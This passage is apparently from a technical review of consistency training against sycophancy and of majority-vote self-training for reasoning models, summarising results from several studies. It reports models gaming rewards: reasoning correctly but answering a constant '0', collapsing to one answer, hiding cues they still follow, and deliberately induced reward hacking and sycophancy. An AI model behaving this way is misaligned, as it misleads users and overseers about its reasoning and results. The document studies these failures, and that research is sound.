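L_BCT = −log π_θ(y | x), with y drawn from π_θ₀(· | x₀)

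Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues, compares the model's activations while it reads the two prompts:

L_ACT = average over ℓ and t of ‖ h_θ,ℓ,t(x) − stopgrad( h_θ₀,ℓ,t(x₀) ) ‖²

The vector h holds the activations at layer ℓ for the word or word fragment at position t. The average covers only the text that ends both prompts, because training on every position was unstable. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying activations from the plain prompt into a run on the cued prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Copying a single layer raised it only to 65%.

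*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) trains the model so that its attention weights over the words of the question match with and without the cue. These weights determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.

*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt. Let p be the share that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p_ref the share that give it when the cue is absent. Each response to the cued prompt earns

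r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.14. When the two rates are equal, every response earns zero.

### Why a constant answer fails and ignoring the cue succeeds

In BCT and ACT, the targets come from a frozen copy of the original model, whose answers vary with the question. A model that answers "A" to everything would match those targets badly, so training against the frozen copy discourages collapse.

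The BCT loss is lowest when the cue has no effect on the trained model's output, whether the cue is right or wrong. Averaged over the responses that the original model might write, the loss is the cross-entropy between the original model's output distribution on x₀, the prompt without the cue, and the trained model's distribution on x, the prompt with the cue. This is lowest when the two distributions are equal, and the original model's distribution on x₀ doesn't depend on the cue. ACT and AttCT likewise have their lowest loss when adding the cue leaves the activations or attention patterns unchanged.

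RMCT has weaker protection against collapse because p_ref comes from the model being trained, not from a frozen copy. A model that answers "D" to everything gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue, so it never earns a negative reward. Only a separate penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model discourages this. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports this collapse in a Gemma model. Five of the seven learning rates tried for RMCT produced a model that gave the same output on at least 95% of validation questions. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that holds the reference rate in place, though they didn't use it in their experiments. When Gupta and colleagues added it, the model still collapsed by this measure at two of four learning rates.

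### Gains against wrong cues

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer. They then tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on the plain questions:

| Model | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
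|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points and mostly kept their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant and gained little. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained it on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy fell to 66.4%, which supports their worry about outdated targets.

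Training a model to resist wrong cues can also make it less likely to mention the cues it still follows. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response that the original model wrote without seeing a cue, so the response never mentions one. A model can therefore lower the BCT loss by leaving the cue out of its explanation while still following it. Imran and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue on questions where it still changed the answer. Both models did so much less often after BCT. RMCT, which rewards only the final choice, mostly preserved these mentions, though GPT-OSS mentioned the cue type used in training less often than before.

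Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, but their sycophancy test contains only wrong suggestions, so a model that responds less to all suggestions, right or wrong, would do well on it.

### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

Gupta and colleagues ran all four methods on the same data and also tested the models with correct cues. They used Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,213 training questions from four multiple-choice datasets. Every cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and 239 of the 1,213 cues were correct. They trained LoRA matrices with each method and averaged the results over three runs.

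All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. The original Gemma switched to the suggested wrong answer on 49.0% of the test questions it had answered correctly without a cue. After training, the rate was between 9.1% (RMCT) and 25.7% (AttCT). For Llama, it fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% (RMCT) and 35.0% (BCT). The improvement carried over less well to five other types of cue, such as an argument for a wrong option, and BCT barely changed Llama's average across those.

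To test correct cues, they took 400 further questions, six wordings and four positions in the prompt. *Harmful-cue following* is the share of correctly answered questions on which a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer. *Helpful-cue following* is the share of wrongly answered questions on which a correct cue makes it give the right answer. They called a method selective if it lowered harmful following by at least 5 points and helpful following by no more than half as much. The table gives both drops in percentage points and, for two positions, the share of harmful following that training removed:

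| Model and method | Helpful drop | Harmful drop | Ratio | Removed, cue before the question | Removed, cue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 30.9 | 25.2 | 1.23 | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 28.0 | 21.2 | 1.32 | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 41.6 | 37.7 | 1.10 | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 | 72.0% | −20.7% |
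| Llama, ACT | 24.7 | 18.6 | 1.33 | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 47.3 | 38.0 | 1.24 | 97.3% | 61.5% |

A selective method would have a ratio of 0.5 or less, and none of the methods comes close. BCT's ratio on Llama is so high mainly because the harmful drop is tiny. BCT made Llama more likely to follow wrong cues at the end of the prompt, which cancelled most of the improvement elsewhere.

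The ratios slightly exaggerate the imbalance, because both models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones before training, so the rate for correct cues had more room to drop. When each drop is divided by its starting rate, the ratios lie between 0.84 and 1.06, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio is 2.30. Apart from that case, training reduced the rates of following correct and wrong cues by roughly the same proportion.

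The two rates also come from different questions, so Gupta and colleagues made a second comparison using the same questions for both kinds of cue. They chose questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training, then added a cue before the options that named either the correct answer or another wrong option. BCT reduced the share of correct cues that Gemma followed from 62% to 6%, and the share of wrong cues from 57% to 5%. The two drops were similar across all methods and both models, with the drop for correct cues between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues. RMCT on Gemma is a partial exception, because the trained model still followed 11% of correct cues but only 4% of wrong ones.

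### A fix tied to the cue's position

The last two columns of the table show how much the result depends on the cue's position. The cue always came before the question in training, and when it was moved to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of harmful following. When the cue came before the options, training reduced the influence of unfamiliar wordings about as much as that of familiar ones, so position seems to matter more than phrasing. This resembles the toy network that learned where stars and moons appeared instead of their shapes. On the training prompts, discounting whatever precedes the question would work as well as discounting a user's guess.

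RMCT on Llama depended least on the cue's position. RMCT on Gemma seems robust too, but that model had moved partway towards giving the same answer every time, and chose "D" on 54% of test questions without a cue. A model that often answers "D" seems to resist any cue naming another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the count without the questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often, and treated every wrong answer as following the cue. By that count, RMCT removed only 10% of harmful cue-following when the cue was at the end of the prompt.

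In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had traced cue following to a few attention heads, small units that move information from one position to another. Some of these heads read the cued letter and others carry its effect to the answer. For the questions that a trained model still got wrong because of a cue, the researchers reset these heads to their values from the plain prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, resetting the cue-following heads had corrected 82% of such errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama, so the remaining errors still depend on the same heads as before training.

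For ACT and AttCT, most of the change happens in layers before these heads. Copying the attention weights from one of two blocks of earlier layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Training appears to weaken the cue before it reaches the heads that use it, which would affect correct suggestions as much as wrong ones.

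### Attempts to make the training selective

If the targets cause the problem because they don't depend on whether the cue is right, better targets should help. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT, one of which used the correct labels. It kept the model's own answer when that was right, replaced a wrong answer with the right one when the cue was right, and dropped all other questions. On Gemma, this lowered the ratio from 1.26 to 1.06, but it also shrank the harmful drop from 30.4 points to 22.9.

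The other version treated the cue as testimony from someone who is right with probability r. It drew the target answer a with a probability proportional to

p₀(a) × r if the cue names a, and p₀(a) × (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise

where p₀ is the original model's distribution without the cue and K is the number of options. With r = 0.8 on Gemma, the harmful drop fell to 19.1 points and the ratio rose to 1.45. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful following when averaged over the four positions.

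Placing the training cues at all four positions changed where BCT worked. For cues at the end of the prompt, BCT removed 93% of harmful following on Gemma, up from 18%, and on Llama it reduced harmful following by 55% where it had previously increased it by 21%. But on Llama the reduction for cues at the front was halved. The ratios stayed at 1.25 and 1.42, so more varied views broadened the invariance without making it more discriminating.

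As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same self-written answers with the cue removed, so that training never compared two views. On Gemma, this reduced following of the trained cue by about two thirds as much as BCT did, but on Llama it increased cue following. Part of BCT's effect on Gemma may therefore have little to do with consistency.

The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. Gupta and colleagues wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 held, including the prediction that every method would lower helpful following in every run. They made no predictions about the ratios or the same-question comparison, which were exploratory. But the pattern recurred at neighbouring learning rates, so it is less likely to be an accident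 of tuning.

### Consistency training on models that already misbehave

All these experiments started from ordinary models that mostly gave reasonable answers to plain questions. Africa and Mani instead fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods to the resulting 108 misaligned models.

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model wrote its own training answers. Depending on the method, it kept the response it was most confident in, had a separate ranking model choose among responses produced in different ways, kept only answers that agreed across formats, revised its own draft, or graded its own response.

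The misbehaviours were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice), reliance on a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, models were trained on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it, then tested on problems in which the user's answer was wrong.

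| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy usually got worse, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues found with the same two methods, though for BCT the increase was too irregular to rule out chance. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to their starting models, which were already sycophantic. The models' answers to plain prompts often contained sycophancy, so training copied it. In line with this, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on base Llama models but left it almost unchanged on versions already trained with human feedback.

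They also prove when choosing among a model's own responses can increase the risk of misalignment. Suppose a method draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that risk. If η never rises as s rises, the reverse holds.

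For example, suppose half of all responses score high and half score low, and 60% of the high scorers are misaligned compared with 40% of the low scorers. A random response is misaligned half the time. The higher-scoring of two random responses is a high scorer three quarters of the time, so it is misaligned 55% of the time. The highest-scoring of four is misaligned about 59% of the time.

In practice, η was nearly flat, usually varying by less than 10 points, so the proposition predicts that selection has little effect. Africa and Mani also found that k = 1, which involves no selection, suppressed reward hacking about as well as larger values of k. They conclude that the suppression comes mainly from a shift in the training distribution, since self-written answers differ in content and style from the model's usual output.

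This explanation fits sycophancy less well. When Africa and Mani trained models on a single self-written answer per question, with no scoring or revision, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model kept its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its draft. Selection or revision therefore seems to matter for sycophancy, and Africa and Mani say a complete causal account is still missing.

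They suggest that a consistency method may reinforce a fault that looks the same in every view and weaken one that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, the two models' answer distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, the researchers induced all these faults deliberately, and misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training may have a different structure.

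### Cues that are right half the time

A task loss can also weaken cues. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) adds claims such as "90% of people choose X" to questions and makes them right in half of the cases. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. When the claim is wrong, a correct answer earns a bonus and the claimed answer incurs a penalty. When the claim is right, any wrong answer incurs a penalty, but a correct answer earns no bonus, so that always agreeing isn't advantageous.

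They argue that a model can gain nothing from a claim that is right half the time. This is true for questions with two options, the format of their evaluations. With four options, such a claim would be useful evidence, because a random guess is right only a quarter of the time.

The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 70.1% to 83.3% when the cues were misleading. It also helped with types of cue that never appeared in training. It is less clear how much it weakened the influence of the trained cue. On 246 validation questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% without a claim, from 71.3% to 78.3% with a right claim, and from 63.3% to 68.7% with a wrong claim. The accuracy gap between right and wrong claims grew from 8.0 points to 9.6. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. With so few questions, neither change is firm evidence, but much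 of the benefit seems to come from answering better in general.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that objectives like this one may keep correct cues effective, because they don't reward ignoring them. But Wang and colleagues intend their best policy to ignore the cue completely. Performance holds up under correct cues because the model is more often right on its own.

### When ignoring a cue is a fault

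About 20% of the cues in Gupta and colleagues' training data were correct, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that discounted the cues correctly learned that they were unreliable in that data. The model also can't tell from the wording of a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", whether it is correct, because correct and incorrect cues are worded the same way. When a correct cue fixes a wrong answer, the improvement is therefore partly luck, and a model that no longer benefits from such cues hardly shows poor judgement.

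A model can use cues selectively when the speaker is reliable and the model knows something about the question. Suppose there are four options and the speaker is right 80% of the time. Under the formula for weighing testimony, the cue multiplies the odds of the named option by 0.8 ÷ (0.2/3) = 12. A model that had given that option a probability of 5% should raise it to 39% and probably still prefer its own answer, while one that had given it 30% should raise it to 84% and follow the cue. If the speaker is right only 25% of the time, the factor is 1 and the cue should change nothing. The original models were slightly selective in the same-question comparison, where they followed 58% to 66% of correct cues and 56% to 59% of wrong ones.

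A model that always discounts suggestions will therefore treat some users' suggestions wrongly. The harm arises when the model's output stays the same for inputs that should change it, as when the digit classifiers kept their answer after the digit had changed. For example, a user who points out an arithmetic mistake gives the model a reason it can check, but the correction may begin with the same words as a guess with no reason behind it.

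Gupta and colleagues tested cues that came with an argument for a wrong option, but none backed by valid evidence, so their results don't show whether the habit of disregarding cues extends to valid evidence. Other work suggests that it can. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a two-turn test to separate giving in to unsupported pressure from revising an answer in response to real evidence. Representative remedies for sycophancy, applied during or after training, often improved either resistance to pressure or responsiveness to evidence at the expense of the other, even when the training aimed at both. Giving in and revising appear to rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Adjusting activations to target only the unwanted behaviour brought modest gains that varied by model.

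*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the same trade-off across a range of models. Models that adopted more of a user's claims also made more use of helpful information in the prompt, and instructions or activation changes meant to reduce sycophancy tended to lower both. Half of the test questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, paired with a statement of the correct answer. A model that simply ignores the user's claims would fail those questions but pass any test with only wrong claims.

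## Reasoning models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Consistency training against cues compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt, while majority-vote training compares its answers to a single version. The model attempts the same question many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and training rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer. A model can still earn this reward without using the question, for example by always answering "0", because all its attempts then agree.

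Developers use the method on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. They usually train them on problems with known answers, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Voting needs no answer key. It relies on the observation that a model's most common answer to a maths problem is right more often than a single attempt.

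### From votes to updates

Suppose the model writes G responses to a question, and m is their most common final answer. The reward for response i is

rᵢ = 1 if response i ends in m, and 0 otherwise

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, turns these rewards into updates by comparing each response with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

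Training makes responses with a positive *advantage* Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and it penalises the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before training.

Suppose the right answer is 15, and of eight responses, five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. If an answer key sets the rewards, the two right responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. If a vote among the responses sets them, the five that give 12 have an advantage of 0.77 and the other three −1.29, so training pushes the model away from the right answer.

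A model that answers "0" to every question receives the maximum reward of 1 for every response. A model that is always right receives the same reward, as does one that gives a different wrong answer to each question but repeats it in every response to that question. In all three cases, the rewards within a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the vote no longer changes the model.

### Why the leading answer grows

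A short derivation shows what voting does to one question, if training could adjust the answers to each question separately. Let p be the probability of the leading answer m, and assume that the model takes enough samples for m to win the vote. A simple update multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

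p_new = p·e^η / ( p·e^η + 1 − p )

The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^η at every step. Subtracting the mean reward, as GRPO does, has no effect because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the step size. All the other answers shrink by the same factor, so m remains the most likely answer. If e^η is 1.5 and m starts at 40%, it rises to 50%, 60% and 69% in the first three steps and is above 97% after ten.

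The derivation doesn't depend on whether m is right. The vote gives every response the same reward as an answer key would if the most common answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, training teaches the model to give it every time. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts, but its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. Training it to always give those most common answers would raise its accuracy from 40% to 60% and make its errors on the remaining questions permanent.

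When two answers are nearly tied, chance can decide which one the model learns to give consistently. If one has a probability of 52% and the other 48%, the less likely answer wins a majority vote of 32 samples about 41% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins.

A model can lock in a wrong answer to one question without giving that answer to every question. If 12 is the most common answer to a question, a response of "0" gets no reward, so the derivation predicts that each question keeps its own most common answer. But a real model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes "0" more probable on one may do the same on others. A collapse to a single answer could plausibly begin with hard problems, where the attempts scatter and a common small number can win with few votes. Each win would make that number more probable on other questions, until it became the most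 common answer even where no attempt had given it before.

### Early gains and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training long enough to see both the benefit and the collapse. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra training on mathematical text, and sampled 32 responses to each of 16 problems per step. They trained it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses. They trained separate models on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

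At its peak, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets. When trained on MATH or AIME problems, the model peaked at the same accuracy as one trained with an answer key. When trained on DAPO, its accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with the key, and then fell.

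Other comparisons also favour voting in the early stages. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared an existing vote-based method with GRPO on known answers, using three models. For each model, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, rose from 63.6% before training to 67.8% with voting and 67.4% with known answers.

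In the DAPO run, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply just as test accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Because the surrounding text was close to random, checking whether the responses varied would not have revealed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar decline on MATH when they trained for more than two passes through the problems, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

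The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its weight was 0.001, so raising the probability of some final answer from one in a million to certainty would add only about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014, to the penalty if the rest of the response stayed as likely as before. If the leading answer to a question has 60% of the votes, switching to a unanimous answer raises the average reward by 0.4. The incoherent text must have made the actual penalty larger, but evidently not enough to outweigh the gain in reward.

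Accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice, since one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps at 16 problems per step. Lock-in from repeated votes on the same question therefore can't explain how the collapse began. The model must have carried a habit from one question to the next, and the early gains must have spread in the same way.

Training on a much smaller dataset produced lock-in without the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers, its responses again converged to a single answer for nearly every problem. But accuracy stayed high, so the model cannot have been giving the same answer to all of them. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the votes soon become unanimous and the updates stop, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's attempts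 still disagree. The easiest way to make the attempts agree on all of those problems may be to give every problem the same answer.

### Right working, wrong answer

The collapsed DAPO model no longer wrote any reasoning, but a model can also keep reasoning about the question and then ignore the result. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models with GRPO on 1,024 problems each, taking votes over 16 responses. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. (One passage in their appendix names the 1.5B model instead.)

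The paper includes two of the model's responses from step 846. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 g of water, and the model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 g of sugar. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, and the model correctly derived τ₀/k. But it gave 0 as the final answer to both, and both responses earned the full reward because all the other attempts at the same problem had also ended in 0.

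*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar response from another vote-trained model. The problem was to write a nested fraction in lowest terms as m/n and add m and n. The model found 109/33, added the two numbers to get 142, and in the next sentence gave m + n as 0.

In these responses, the working depends on the question but the final answer doesn't. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it even when the answer doesn't follow from the working. The truth probes failed similarly when they tracked an inserted word even though the activations still contained the right answer. But these are three examples that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how often the working stayed correct.

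### Which models collapsed

Rahman and colleagues found that voting worked only for models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both maths and science. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on maths, its reward rose while its test accuracy fell, though the study doesn't report that the model settled on a single answer. Another label-free reward, based on the model's confidence about each next word, led to collapse in every model they tried, including the maths model.

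Their result for Llama conflicts with two others. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that vote training raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.8% when it was trained with an answer key. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report a rise from 39.2% to 46.8% after vote training on MATH, compared with 47.0% with an answer key, but a rise to only 42.8% after vote training on DAPO. The three studies used different training problems and settings, so a model's family isn't enough to predict whether vote training will help it.

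Rahman and colleagues trace the difference between models to *reasoning faithfulness*, meaning whether the intermediate steps support the final answer, as judged by another language model. When trained on eight maths problems with an answer key, Llama reached a near-perfect training reward much faster than the Qwen models, but more of its correct answers came with steps that didn't justify them. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its poor results.

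To test this explanation, the researchers prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before vote training. They trained one version on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning, and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. Vote training then improved the first version but not the second. Additional training on 52 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical text made the improvement larger, but didn't help on its own. These results are better evidence than the comparison between model families, because the models started from the same weights. However, the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the remedy uses an answer key before the label-free stage begins.

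### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to track accuracy during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of their test sets, so they could have used any one of them to decide when to stop. This method needs only a few labels, but it doesn't change what the reward favours.

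A second remedy is to take a vote among the original model's answers to each problem before training and use the results as fixed labels. A model that always gives the same answer is then rewarded only on problems where that answer matches the label. Training with these labels stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on votes from the current model. BCT and ACT get the same protection from a frozen copy of the original model.

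Fixed labels can work even when many of them are wrong. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct labels on some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama did worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. For the Qwen models, the main danger in voting may therefore be that the labels change with the model, more than that they are wrong.

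Easier problems also delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by how often the original model was right or by how large its majorities were. The second method needs no labels. Neither subset led to collapse within three passes, and both gave about the same accuracy as training on the full set with an answer key. On the subset selected by accuracy, the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from giving a constant answer. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.

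### Voting across rewordings and with a slower teacher

In the first version of Co-rewarding, a method by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, another language model rewords every question. The model being trained answers each wording several times, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. Like a consistency loss, this reward measures whether answers agree across altered versions of an input, but a model that answers "0" to every question still gets the full reward.

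The second version takes the vote from a teacher, a slow moving average of the model being trained, like the one that supplies BYOL's targets. The weight on the teacher's old values rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, and at 0.9999 a hundred steps replace only about 1% of those values. A model that suddenly switched to "0" would lose reward while the teacher still voted for other answers. If the teacher eventually switched to "0" as well, that answer would earn the full reward again, just as a constant code still minimises BYOL's loss. A third version combines the rewording with the teacher.

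The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 and on AMC competition problems, after training on MATH or on 14,000 DAPO problems:

| Source of the reward | MATH-500, trained on MATH | AMC, trained on MATH | MATH-500, trained on DAPO | AMC, trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 21.1% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Answer key | 78.6% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 52.9% |
| Majority vote | 77.4% | 45.3% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
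| Vote on the other wording | 78.8% | 46.1% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 78.0% | 45.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Both | 78.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 49.0% |

When the training set was MATH, all the label-free methods came close to the MATH-500 accuracy achieved by training with the answer key. When it was DAPO, plain voting and voting across wordings gained only about 2 points, while the two methods with a slow teacher gained 7 to 8. During training, accuracy under cross-wording voting stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, while accuracy with a slow teacher stayed stable on both. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may be easier to reword in varied ways.

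Some of the benefit of rewording may come from having more questions. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on both wordings of MATH questions, with each wording labelled by its own vote, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 89.8% to 93.5%. Swapping the labels between the wordings added only 0.2 points. On MATH-500, the extra wordings added 0.4 points and the swap another 1.0. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the swap raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.0% to 50.2% but lowered it on GSM8K.

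Updating the teacher helps more clearly. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and 94.0% on GSM8K with a slowly updated teacher, compared with 78.0% and 88.4% with a fixed one. Slow updates let the teacher use what the model has learned, so it doesn't have to keep repeating its original mistakes.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues try to make the reward depend on the reasoning. They note that a model can earn a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. Their method, CoVo, collects the different final answers the model gives to a question and checks, at each step of a response, which of them is most likely to follow according to the model's probabilities. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most likely. *Volatility* measures how late in the response a different answer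 is still the most likely. Correct responses tended to have high consistency and low volatility, so the method rewards both. It also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the model exploring.

This reward could penalise a response that reaches 142 in its working and then answers 0, if the model gave 142 a higher probability than 0 during the working. The penalty disappears once the model gives 0 the higher probability from the start. If every response to every question ends in 0, there is only one candidate answer, so consistency is 1 and volatility is 0, the best possible scores. The main part of the reward therefore makes the constant answer harder to learn but still fully rewards it once learned.

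CoVo reached 68.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 67.8% for vote training. The difference is two problems out of 500, and vote training had not collapsed in this comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how well CoVo would prevent a collapse.

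## Medical image models trained to answer reworded questions alike

MedGemma-4B, a Google model, gives text answers to questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, it answered "yes" with near certainty to "Is there pleural effusion?", which means fluid around the lung. When the question was reworded as "Is pleural fluid present?", it leaned towards "no", although the right answer was the same.

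A consistency loss can train the model to answer two wordings of a question alike. The wordings are the two views, and both come with the same image, which contains the evidence. Because the loss never compares different images, it does not reward the model for using the image.

### Training with and without labels

Sadanandan and Behzadan use the *margin*, ln p(yes) − ln p(no), to measure how much more probable "yes" is than "no" under the model. For the X-ray above, the margin was 8.75 under the first wording and −0.625 under the second. Counting only those two answers, the probability of "yes" fell from 99.98% to 35%.

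To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 17 of the model's 34 language layers was inactive for the first wording and strongly active for the second. Removing that difference raised the second margin to 2.0, which turned the answer back to "yes" and recovered 28% of the shift. Doing the same with random features recovered 8% on average.

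They therefore inserted LoRA matrices in layers 15 to 19 and froze the image encoder, because the fault seemed to lie in how the model processed text. Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that the model keeps using the image, since the language layers still determine how much the encoder's output affects the answer. The loss was

total = ½ [ KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p) ] − λ [ ln p(y) + ln p′(y) ]

where p and p′ are the model's yes/no distributions for the two wordings, y is the true answer and λ is the weight of the task loss.

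The first training run used only the consistency term. After one pass through the training data, the model answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of test questions whose correct answer was "yes".

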